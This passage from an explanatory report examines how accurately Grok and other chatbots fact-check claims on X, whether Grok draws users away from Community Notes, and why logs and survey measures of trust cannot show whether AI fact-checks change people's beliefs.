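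Harder questions might both discourage reading and cause errors, so this difference alone doesn't prove that reading helps. A further test provides stronger evidence, because one model, gemma-4-31b, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the relevant page itself and none when the researchers gave it the page.

Models can make mistakes even when they have the source document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which gives models a document and tests how often they hallucinate, meaning that they say something the document doesn't support. The leading developers' latest models did so between 6.5% and 19.2% of the time. An unsupported statement may still be true, so this test measures whether a model keeps to the document, whereas Walters and colleagues measured whether its answer was correct.

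The test by Singh and colleagues comes closest to what Grok does on X, because its claims came from X posts. Grok-4.3 scored 83.8 out of 100 on it with search. Together, the results suggest that current models are good at settled questions when they find and read the right page. They are likely to do worse in the first hours of a news story, when that page doesn't exist yet. Grok's replies also give users little help in catching mistakes. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

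### Whether Grok draws people away from Community Notes

A chatbot could also affect beliefs indirectly, if people ask it about a post instead of writing a Community Note that everyone would see. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, Community Notes had significantly fewer requests, contributors, notes and ratings than projected. Renault and colleagues also found a drop in proposed notes. They suspect that chatbots partly replace notes, but say their data can't show that Grok caused the drop.

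Bobek and colleagues found no such connection at the level of individual posts. They studied 69,157 posts on which someone had asked Grok a question. After adjusting for likes, replies, topic and other features, posts with many questions were about as likely to get a note request or a helpful note as posts with few. They conclude that the two systems mostly operate in parallel.

Both findings can be correct. Suppose 10% of posts received a note before Grok's launch. The share then falls to 8% because some volunteers lose interest now that a chatbot does similar work, and it falls equally for all posts, however often people ask Grok about them. Zhou and Hou would find a drop of a fifth, while Bobek and colleagues, who compared posts only after the launch, would find no difference.

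The evidence that Grok caused a drop is still weak. Three months is a short period to base a projection on, and these months included the start of a new American presidency, when political news may have temporarily raised activity. Volunteers may also have been tiring regardless of Grok. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* describes signs of fatigue among contributors and suggests that Grok could speed up the decline.

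If Grok did replace some notes, the main loss would be that fewer people would see the correction, because a public note appears to everyone who sees the post. But most of the posts people ask Grok about would never have had a note. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% displayed one, and it appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. On the other posts, Grok's reply was the only correction or confirmation from either system.

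The relationship has probably changed since these studies, because X now uses questions to Grok to help decide which posts to send to its AI note writers. Asking Grok about a post may therefore make a note on it more likely.

### What people say about trust

Logs from X count requests on that platform but leave out private conversations with chatbots, and they can't show what share of the public checks claims with AI. Researchers can ask people about this directly in surveys, but Glauser notes that far less is known about public views of AI fact-checking than of human fact-checking.

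People's trust in human fact-checkers depends on who the fact-checkers are and how they decide. Glauser describes a study by Martel and colleagues in which both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to ordinary people. But they trusted a jury of ordinary people as much as experts, or more, if the jury was large and politically balanced and had discussed the question. A chatbot is neither a credentialed expert nor a balanced jury, so people may judge it by the company behind it. The survey by Renault and colleagues fits this, since it found that trust in Grok was highly polarised by party.

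In a September 2026 survey, Wack and Warren described Grok to 1,000 American adults and asked how often it answers that a claim is true. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, and the actual figure in their sample of Grok's answers was 51.4%. Americans apparently don't expect Grok to call nearly everything false, as they might if they judged by a professional fact-checker's website. These estimates don't show whether people know how often Grok is right.

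### Why neither logs nor stated trust reveal beliefs

Logs record a person's question and the chatbot's answer, but researchers would also need to know what the person believed before and after to tell whether the answer made their beliefs more accurate. Suppose 1,000 people each ask Grok about one claim, and it answers correctly 800 times. The case in each row of the table would produce the same log.

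| Before asking | Response to Grok | Correct beliefs before | Correct beliefs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people are right | Everyone adopts its verdict | 500 | 800 |
| 500 people are right | Nobody changes their mind | 500 | 500 |
| 900 people are right | Everyone adopts its verdict | 900 | 800 |

The first starting point is plausible for people who doubt the posts they ask about. If half of those posts are true, someone who disbelieved all of them would be right half the time, and a moderately accurate chatbot could help a lot. But someone who tags Grok to win an argument has already made up their mind, and may ignore an answer they dislike or already be right. The request usually doesn't show which kind of person wrote it, because both tend to write just "is this true?"

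People can follow an adviser they say they distrust, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, so stated trust is not a reliable measure of whether they follow a chatbot. Even an accurate measure of trust wouldn't show whether their beliefs become more accurate, because high trust in Grok helps people when it is right about a vaccine myth but harms them when it is wrong about an airport.

Renault and colleagues supplemented their logs with a survey experiment for this purpose, and found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate. But the participants had signed up for a survey, while users of X ask about posts that caught their attention, often in the middle of a dispute. X could test the effect on those users by delaying Grok's reply to a random share of them and asking both groups what they believe before the delayed replies arrive.
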